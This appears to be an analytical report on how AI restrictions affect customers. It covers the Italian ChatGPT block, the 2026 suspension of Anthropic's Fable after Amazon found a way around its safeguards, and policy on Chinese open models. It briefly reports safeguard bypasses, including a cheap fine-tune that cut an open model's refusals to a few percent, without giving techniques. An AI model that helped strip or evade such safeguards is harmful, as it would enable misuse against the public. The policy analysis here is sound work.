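Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied how the block affected programmers' output. They compared professional users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, in Italy with similar users in Austria and France, more than 8,000 people in all. They used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in Austria and France after the block from the change in Italy over the same days. This removes influences common to all three countries, such as the approach of Easter.

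The main measure was whether a programmer published a release, meaning a finished version of a program, on a given day. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points on the first two working days of the block, about half the average of 2.4%. The difference was not significant over the next three working days.

The estimated fall of one half is very uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from about a tenth to about nine-tenths. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found no clear change in the programmers' total activity on GitHub, and no effect on those who listed no organisation. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) estimated a smaller immediate fall in Italian programmers' productivity, of 8.7%.

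Many Italians seem to have kept using ChatGPT. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose after the block began, as did use of Tor, a program that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that output dipped because programmers spent time getting around the block. Bonabi and colleagues point out that evasion also makes a ban's effect look smaller than it is, because some people counted as blocked still had access.

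None of this evidence measures whether users moved to open models, and in April 2023 they had little to move to. Copies of Meta's first Llama model had begun to circulate only weeks earlier, and it was much weaker than ChatGPT. Other closed models were better than Llama. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy, and lists Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives. The Italian case mainly shows that a national block may not make customers switch at all if they can evade it, though a bank with a legal department is less likely to try that than a programmer working alone.

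### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", citing national security. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the designation meant the department and its partners could no longer use the company's products.

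A defence contractor that relied on Claude could not switch to an older version, because the designation covered all of Anthropic. It had to find another supplier or do without. The dispute may therefore be a good test of where customers go when they lose access to all of a closed developer's models.

Open models appeal to a military customer that objects to a supplier's conditions, because the developer can't enforce them on a private server. But the strongest open models were Chinese, and the Pentagon would presumably not accept those. An American open model such as Nvidia's Nemotron would be easier to approve but less capable. So Anthropic's closed American rivals probably had more to gain than open developers did. Contract records could confirm this if they listed the models that contractors used before and after February.

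The designation did not deter private investors. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that they valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. In late July, *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) described the company as blacklisted by the Pentagon and still the most valuable start-up in the world. Some private customers may have bought more from Anthropic because they admired its refusal. We can't infer this from the valuation, because investors were also paying for Claude's popularity with programmers, which had nothing to do with the Pentagon.

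### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, without success. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. its customers had lost access to the model.

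The letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without an export licence, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models were unaffected, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

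The government did not publish the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the government stretched both. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and most customers use Claude remotely. One customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

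Anthropic also disputed the danger. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7, from the open developer Moonshot. If so, suspending Fable did little to stop attackers from reproducing that attack.

Officials, however, regarded Mythos as more dangerous than any other model, so they may have worried less about this attack than about the capabilities a better bypass would unlock. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's designation had led some people to speculate that the government was targeting the company.

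On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted American organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable, but on less attractive terms. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often, sending them to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, a deadline Anthropic later extended, and would then have to pay extra for it.

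### The two-week delay to GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but offered them only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for the limited release and knew who the partners were. The company objected to making such a process "the long-term default".

The general launch followed on 9 July, after further government testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

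Customers didn't lose any existing access under this restriction, since they could keep using GPT-5.5 while they waited. The restriction doesn't seem to have done OpenAI lasting harm either. The company's annualised revenue rose 35% early in the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, and the Financial Times' *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) attributes some of the improvement to GPT-5.6. Revenue might have grown faster without the delay, but probably not by much.

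### Where Fable's users went

The best evidence on the June suspension comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can label work with the name of the model that helped. Hua used these labels to follow 297 GitHub users who had tried Fable in the three days before the suspension.

In those three days, 82% of their labelled pull requests (proposed code changes) named Fable. During the suspension, under 1% did, and 75% named Opus 4.8. After Fable came back, only 27% named it.

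Fable's users seem to have managed well without it during the suspension. Hua compared them with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 throughout, and estimated that access to Fable raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3, so the true effect may be zero. Fable's users opened about five pull requests a day during the suspension, roughly as many as before and after. Programmers who can get the same amount done with Opus have little reason to look for another company's model.

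Acceptance is a lenient standard, because the programmers themselves accepted 95% of the pull requests in Hua's sample. The bigger problem for studying switching is that the labels name only Claude models, so any work a programmer moved to an open model would not appear in the labelled data. Hua also counted these programmers' unlabelled work, which rules out a collapse in their output, but some of that work could have been done with rival tools.

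Business spending in the following months supports this. Gizmodo reported in August that Fable made up 11% of spending on Anthropic among 70,000 businesses covered by data from the payments company Ramp, far less than Opus 4.8's share. Fable had been back for weeks by then, so its price of $50 per million output tokens explains the low share better than the suspension does. Anthropic launched Opus 5 in late July, and these businesses were soon spending more on it than on Fable, having found a cheaper model without leaving Anthropic.

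Programmers also tend to stay with their provider when it retires a model for ordinary commercial reasons. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied GitHub projects that had to replace a model retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of 2,236 changes that named the replacement, only 8% switched to another provider. Another 16% added a second provider and kept the first. Projects whose software had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest.

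A retirement is less disruptive than a government order, since the provider gives notice and recommends a successor. But Fable's users had an obvious successor too. Kim's figures would be less useful for predicting the effects of a ban like the Pentagon's on all of a company's models, or of a rule that made every closed developer's service worse.

### Did open models gain from the suspension?

*Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes analysts who expected the directive to push companies and governments towards models that Washington couldn't switch off. Shares in Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the open model GLM, rose by more than 30% on the first trading day after the directive. But Zhipu had also just begun to release GLM-5.2, which gave investors another reason to buy. Not everyone who wanted a replacement wanted an open model. Japan suggested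 that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence.

Zhipu took advantage of the timing by opening GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June at 5:21 p.m., the same time of day that Anthropic had received its letter the day before. Cohere and Moonshot also released open models that week. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) presents these models as ready substitutes for Fable, but concedes that the companies had not built them in response to the ban.

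*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, has the most detailed usage figures. It totals the text that customers sent to each developer's models through OpenRouter. The table regroups the post's weekly shares. The directive came on the fourth day of the second week.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | Zhipu | Four other Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 13.9% | 0% | 66.8% |
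| 9–15 | 20.7% | 11.6% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 12.0% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 59.1% |

The other Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent) lost far more share than Anthropic did. Including Zhipu, the five Chinese developers had a combined 67.6% in the week of the directive and 65.8% two weeks later. Zhipu may have taken Anthropic's share, as the post concludes, but the table is also consistent with most of its new business having come from customers switching between open models, such as from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2.

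The daily figures also suggest that Zhipu's growth came from its new model. In the first three days without Fable, use of GLM models was between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, below their usual 63 billion. It jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 more widely. If customers had urgently needed to replace Fable, some should have tried the existing GLM model over that weekend or on the Monday.

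Anthropic's own decline looks smaller when measured from the week before Fable's launch rather than from the second week, which included the excitement of the launch. Its share was down by 1.5 percentage points from that earlier week, but its volume was up by more than a fifth because the market had grown.

These numbers are rough, so a difference of a point or two means little. The post lists Zhipu at 0% in the first two weeks, although its daily figures imply nearly 2%. The listed shares also add up to almost 100% in the first week but only 95% in the last.

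On OpenRouter, as on Vercel's gateway, open models had been gaining well before the directive. In OpenRouter's figures for the ten largest developers, compiled in Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), closed models led by 60% to 40% in March, but the positions had reversed by mid-June. None of these figures shows a jump for open models as a whole after the directive. So far, the evidence that the suspension drove customers to open models consists mostly of anecdotes, forecasts and one company's share price.

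### Why nineteen days is a poor test

Fable had been on sale for three days when it became unavailable, so few companies could have built much on it that needed replacing. Anthropic also called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. Customers who believed this could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime instead of changing supplier.

Even customers who want to switch can take longer than 19 days. In Kim's study, among projects that replaced a retired model only after it had shut down, 9% did so within a week and 27% within a month. Some of these were probably hobby projects that nobody was in a hurry to fix. But a bank that started security checks on an open model in mid-June might well still have been doing them when Fable returned.

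The directive was also much narrower than the rules that most worry closed developers. It removed two models, and customers could still use every other model from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The diversion ratio to open models would probably be higher under a rule that applied to every leading closed developer. Because the directive was an emergency order about one security flaw, the response to it is very weak evidence of how customers would react to a yearly audit or a published safety plan.

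June's figures may understate the effect. A company alarmed by the suspension might have prepared an open model as a backup without sending it much work. The backup would hardly show up in token counts until another closed model became unavailable, when the company could switch in an afternoon. The 16% in Kim's data who added a second provider were hedging in roughly this way. A second suspension might therefore lead more customers to switch than the first did, particularly if it lasted longer.

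### Data that would settle it

OpenRouter's records of individual requests are better evidence than the totals it publishes. a16z has used those records to follow groups of customers over time, and the same approach could work for June. A researcher could match each account that used Fable before the suspension with a similar account that used Opus 4.8 and never tried Fable. Both groups would have seen the same publicity for GLM-5.2, but only the Fable users would have lost access to a model they were using.

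Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first group had been using 100 billion tokens of Fable a week, and that its weekly use of open models rose from 20 billion to 35 billion tokens during the suspension. If the second group's use of open models rose from 20 billion to 30 billion over the same weeks, then 10 billion of the first group's increase would probably have happened anyway. That would leave 5 billion due to the suspension, or 5% of the lost Fable use, rather than the 15 billion that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. The researcher should repeat the calculation with spending or completed tasks.

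Spending records like Ramp's would also cover companies that buy directly from Anthropic instead of through OpenRouter, but spending on an open model rented from Amazon might appear only as part of a general cloud bill.

The directive would have produced much better evidence if Anthropic had been able to check its customers' nationality. Americans would have kept Fable while foreigners lost it, and researchers could have compared similar American and foreign companies. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 did give access to only some customers, but OpenAI chose partners it trusted, and they probably used AI differently from everyone else. The most useful case would be a restriction that affected only some of a group of similar customers and lasted several months, long enough for a cautious company to finish testing an alternative.

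## Could the restrictions fall on open models instead?

Less than three weeks after the US government let Anthropic restore Claude Fable 5, officials were discussing limits on the Chinese open models that might have replaced it. Such limits would work against the effect critics of AI regulation predict, because customers leaving a closed model would have fewer alternatives. They would also be harder to enforce than the order against Fable.

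### From Kimi K3 to the industry letter

On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Axios reported that some officials wanted to revive earlier plans to keep American companies away from Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The department had also circulated a draft rule against Chinese open models, based on its powers over technology supply chains, but officials halted it because they feared it would harm innovation. The White House had considered an executive order that would let businesses use Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for data leaks.

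K3's strong performance revived these plans, as did the departure of officials who favoured open competition, such as Sriram Krishnan. One person close to the government told Axios that every three to five months, a leading AI company or its allies proposed banning open models. This anonymous claim is hard to check, but it may help explain why some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban.

The administration also accused Moonshot of theft. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that steal from American companies through distillation. By 24 July, White House officials were saying that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick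 wrote that several people he had spoken to couldn't see how this was possible, because Fable had hardly been available. Customers had access to it for about 18 days, in two periods, before K3 came out. That left little time to build a model around Fable's outputs, though Moonshot could have used them late in training or used older Claude models earlier.

The letter defending open weights is dated 24 July. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) credits Microsoft with organising it, while Techdirt credits Nvidia. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. The first 25 signatories included the security company CrowdStrike and the defence contractor Palantir. By 2 August there were 235, including Amazon.

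Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not initially sign the letter. Their absence attracted attention, and OpenAI and Google signed within days. OpenAI's signature seems to conflict with its reported warnings to policymakers about powerful open models. But the letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions", so a signatory could still support restrictions it thought well timed. Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic had never released an open model.

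### Competition, safety and defence

The letter's signatories argue that open models create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as between model developers. A business can use a cheap specialised model for routine work, pay for a leading model only when it needs one, and keep what it has built when it changes supplier. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to pay for shared training data and evaluation tools.

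In Anthropic's reply of 27 July, Dario Amodei agreed with much of this. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks this danger is the same whether or not the model is open, and that the worst case might be a model that China trains in secret for its army.

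Amodei also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may make these risks worse, but points out that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers, so forbidding them to use Chinese models would do little to prevent attacks. This is a good argument, and it runs against Anthropic's commercial interest.

On safety, the signatories compare open models to open-source software, which many programmers can check for faults. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can read trillions of weights and correct a fault the way a programmer can in source code. Outside researchers can still run more kinds of test on weights they possess than on a model they reach through an API. Amodei doubts that this necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and the signatories offer no measurements that would settle the question.

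Both sides can cite real attacks. Hugging Face used an open model against the July break-in, which supports the signatories' claim that defenders need open models. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes breaches in late September and early October at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

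Amodei thinks biology may favour attackers much more strongly than cybersecurity does. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while defences would take years to develop and distribute. A software company can often patch a flaw in days. The signatories' argument about defence is therefore most persuasive for cyberattacks, and they don't discuss biological weapons.

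### Anthropic's three proposals and the objection to them

Amodei proposed three measures in place of a ban:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says brings Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier even though they have fewer chips.
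- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

In his headline, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting "to ban everything that makes [open models] good". Amodei's own description of distillation supports the objection. If distillation keeps Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier, ending it would leave their open models further behind. Chip controls would widen the gap, and mandatory tests could stop the release of any open model that still caught up. Fewer customers would want to use open models, even though they would still be free to.

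Masnick also finds the complaint about distillation hypocritical. Closed developers trained their models on other people's writing, and Anthropic paid a large settlement over pirated books. This weakens any claim that Moonshot has wronged Anthropic, but it matters less for Amodei's security argument, which would apply even if Anthropic had no moral claim to its models' outputs.

Anthropic's best reply is that the first two measures don't depend on whether a model is open. They would hold back a secret Chinese military model as much as K3. They wouldn't affect an open model that Nvidia, Reflection or Mistral trained on legally bought chips without distilling a rival's model, and these companies might gain users if Chinese models fell behind. But most of the best open models in 2026 were Chinese, so American businesses would have had weaker open models to choose from until another developer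 caught up.

Some opponents also doubt that the measures would work. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. Moonshot published its weights partly because it was short of chips, so tighter controls might weaken Chinese models without making them less open.

The letter's signatories accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern. They want targeted legal and commercial remedies, because developers also routinely use distillation to improve and evaluate models. Amodei says he wants the same thing. They will probably disagree about how a government distinguishes unlawful extraction from routine distillation.

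### Is mandatory testing neutral?

Open and closed models face the same questions in mandatory testing, but wrongly passing a dangerous open model can do more harm because the danger lasts longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers wrongly pass five dangerous models of each kind. The closed developers withdraw theirs after a month on average, while the open models stay dangerous for two years, until defences improve. The open models create 120 model-months of danger, compared with 5 for the closed ones.

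To bring the open models' total down to 5, the testers could miss only about one dangerous model in 480, instead of one in 20. A regulator therefore has to choose between two policies that could each reasonably be called neutral: the same pass mark for everyone, which leaves more danger from open models, or a much stricter test for open models, which fewer would pass.

The example somewhat overstates the advantage of closed developers, because it assumes that they notice misuse and act on it, and that nobody steals their weights. If someone stole a closed model's weights, the developer could not recall them, just as Moonshot could not recall K3.

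Testers would also have to examine open models without their safeguards, which can be cheap to remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House investigators found that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

A closed developer has more options than an open one after a bad result. An American developer reported in September that the Zhipu model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic could limit Mythos to selected partners, but Zhipu could do the same only by keeping its weights private. A rule that allowed restricted release would therefore let some dangerous closed models onto the market while keeping equally dangerous open models off it.

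That outcome may be justified, because the restrictions on the closed model would do some good. Open developers might also find ways to pass. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which could make open models safer, presumably by confining dangerous knowledge to parts that a developer can leave out. Most business customers want help with customer service or ordinary programming, and wouldn't need a model that can design a virus.

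Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the industry letter that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to excuse them from requirements to reduce risk. The administration reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review a week or two after the letter, so the campaign may have helped, though officials had other reasons for the exemption.

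Another weakness of national testing is that, if only the United States required it, Reflection and Nvidia might have to delay their models while Moonshot published from China. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push users worldwide towards Chinese models, because many universities, start-ups and governments will build on open models anyway. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He hopes China will cooperate at least on biological weapons, which it also has reason to fear.

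### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They used three American companies as examples, including Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

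The delivery company DoorDash told the investigators that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running them. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on one of Moonshot's models. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. As far as Bot Mutiny could tell from the parts it reviewed, the chairmen don't accuse any of the three of breaking the law.

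Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year. The chairmen conclude that businesses choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American models, and that the United States has no competitive open alternative. They attribute much of China's progress to distillation. They also believe Beijing is using state support and low prices to make foreign businesses dependent on Chinese models, and that the risks are growing as the models improve.

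The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's cheap network equipment, which spread across rural America before Congress paid $5 billion to replace it and similar equipment from ZTE. They expect the models to be hard to remove too. But DoorDash told them that it could move most uses to another model almost immediately, and that the hardest replacement would take up to six months. That is inconvenient but far less work than rebuilding a telephone network. The chairmen are more convincing when they say the models are hard to trace, since a company can rename a model and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from.

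Their twelve recommendations include an American initiative to build open-weight models, a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the components in an AI product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley quotes, thinks companies will always put a lower upfront cost ahead of security.

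Those restrictions alone would leave Airbnb free to use Qwen for customer service. But the rule on contract work could still have a wide effect, because a software company that sells the same product to a government department and to private customers might find it simpler to remove Chinese models from both versions.

### What each measure could reach

The measures under discussion would bind different people, and most would miss copies that users already have.

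| Measure | Who would have to comply | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement ban | Agencies and their suppliers | Other private use |
| Chip export controls | Sellers of chips and equipment | Models that developers have already trained |
| Export licences for American weights | American developers | Chinese models and weights already public |
| Sanctions for distillation | The foreign developer's business partners | People who downloaded its weights for free |
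| Block on a developer's own app or API | The developer and app stores | Copies on American servers |
| Ban on hosting a model | American cloud companies | Private servers and foreign hosts |
| Licences to publish weights | Developers within American reach | Developers abroad |

Zhipu's experience suggests that an Entity List designation doesn't block American access to a developer's technology, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes it as a way to do so. Zhipu is already on the list, yet more than two dozen hosts were selling its GLM 5.3 Flash in September. The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy American technology, but Americans can download its weights without selling Zhipu anything.

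Blocking Chinese companies' own services would miss much of the use that worries the chairmen. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer or made a commercial agreement with one. A ban on hosting would affect Airbnb, because it runs Qwen on a service provider's infrastructure. Officials enforcing such a ban would need to know which models each provider was running, including models that customers had altered and renamed. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, concludes that downloadable weights could make a complete ban nearly impossible to enforce.

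Export licences for American weights would address a different fear, that foreign adversaries will use American models. Gomes notes that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule covered some closed models' weights but excluded published ones. Extending it to open models would require developers to check who was downloading them. According to Just Security, that would destroy open access and do little about misuse in the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

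Rules against distillation are hard to enforce because the closed developer holds most of the evidence, and it can see suspicious accounts but not what customers do with the answers. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Sanctions might deter the next attempt, but they couldn't remove what a published model had already learned. A rule against distillation also wouldn't cover training data that Chinese developers buy openly. American data-labelling firms reportedly earn about $500 million a year from such sales.

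Using sanctions or supply-chain rules against published models would also face a legal obstacle, because both rest largely on a 1977 emergency powers law that exempts "informational materials" from control. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they stopped restrictions on TikTok in 2020. It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as informational material, and a court would probably have to decide that before the government could enforce a broad ban.

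### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

A law that required permission to publish weights would face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official approval before publication.

The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. The State Department, citing its export rules, refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program and a paper about it. According to an essay on the legal site Lawfare, a federal district court held that his source code was speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court agreed in 1999, but it withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, which makes the case a weaker precedent.

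Bernstein wrote source code that other programmers could read, but weights come from a training process, and even experts can't read ideas from them directly. A court might therefore treat weights more like a machine than a text. Another Lawfare essay argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to protection as pure speech. If a court agreed, the government would have to show that a licensing rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Preventing a pandemic would surely qualify, but protecting American companies from cheaper competition would not.

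In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly and go to court to keep a film from the public, and required the court to rule promptly. A licensing office for weights could follow the same procedure, but it would need clear criteria and enough technical staff to finish its tests on time.

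Restrictions on foreign companies may be easier to defend. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, largely because of the data TikTok collected. That reasoning applies well to DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to China, but poorly to a copy of Qwen on an American server. To restrict that copy, the government would need another justification, such as hidden flaws in the model.

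### In force by December 2026

The main measure aimed directly at a Chinese AI developer is a Department of Homeland Security order on DeepSeek. It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions if removal would interfere with essential work. The order is dated 24 July, the same day as the industry letter, but the government did not publish it until 20 October.

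Most of the department's stated reasons concern data that users send to DeepSeek's servers, but the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. A supplier therefore can't avoid it by running the weights on servers in the United States. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that such products will be difficult to find. The order doesn't restrict private businesses or individuals, according to *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026).

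The order also doesn't cover agencies' national security systems, but a law passed in December 2025 restricts DeepSeek on some of them. Several states restricted DeepSeek on government devices early in 2025. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would extend the federal ban to all AI models from foreign adversaries. Congress had not passed it by October, when the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) quoted him promoting it. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

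Of Amodei's three proposals, the government has gone furthest on chips. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in its chip controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. The agencies' September advisory on distillation was a warning rather than a rule, and federal testing remained voluntary.

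None of these measures stops an ordinary American business from downloading a Chinese open model or renting it from an American host. The supply could still shrink without US action. The House chairmen cite reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

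## How do governments copy one another's AI rules?

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice of a rule changes the chance that another will adopt it. AI rules have spread quickly from California to other American states and into bills before Congress, but less reliably from Europe, even though the EU passed its law first.

### Learning, competition, imitation and coercion

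Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied how restrictions on smoking spread among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence of four mechanisms. A city might learn that a rule had worked elsewhere. It might respond to economic competition, for instance by not restricting smoking in restaurants if smokers could easily drive to restaurants in the next town. It might imitate a larger city that it admired. Or the state government might coerce it, most forcefully by passing a law that overrode local ones.

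Competition can also encourage adoption, because businesses often benefit when neighbouring places have the same rules. Unlike imitation, learning involves looking at a policy's results. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after seeing someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off a garage roof because an older brother did. They found that the effect of imitation faded soonest, and that large cities learned more from others and imitated less than small ones did.

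*Transnational diffusion* uses much the same four categories for policies that spread between countries. But similar laws are only weak evidence of diffusion, because two legislatures may pass them in response to the same problem without either paying attention to the other. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion from convergence, which means that different states' policies become more alike.

### The Brussels effect

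Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on rules elsewhere. In its de facto form, companies follow an EU rule worldwide because that is easier than making two versions of a product. In its de jure form, other legislatures enact similar rules. The de facto form can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already follows the EU rule may want its domestic competitors to have the same costs.

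Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked when each form of the Brussels effect should hold for the AI Act, then only a proposal. They thought the de facto effect would be stronger if companies couldn't afford to leave the EU market, which they estimated at 5–20% of worldwide AI spending. The EU's rules would also have to be stricter than other countries' and well enforced, and customers would have to keep buying despite higher prices or fewer features.

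The cost of making two versions depends on how early in development they have to differ. Suppose training a model costs $500 million and following an EU rule about training adds $20 million (both figures are invented). One compliant model for the whole world costs $520 million, while separate models for Europe and everywhere else cost more than $1 billion. A company would probably sell the compliant model everywhere. But if the rule only requires a notice on a chatbot, the company can cheaply show the notice only to Europeans. Tesla similarly used a software update to limit its Autopilot system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

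Siegmann and Anderljung expected the de jure effect to be strongest in countries that trade heavily with the EU. They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the AI Act, because China had borrowed from European law on privacy, chemicals and competition. If European ideas reached American law, they expected states to adopt them first and Congress later.

### How well the predictions have held up

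The evidence for a de facto effect is mixed. The leading closed developers generally publish one safety framework for all their customers, in Europe and elsewhere. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act became law, so the Act is not the only reason for them. Some companies have also launched products late in Europe, as Siegmann and Anderljung warned they might. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 and to the EU two months later.

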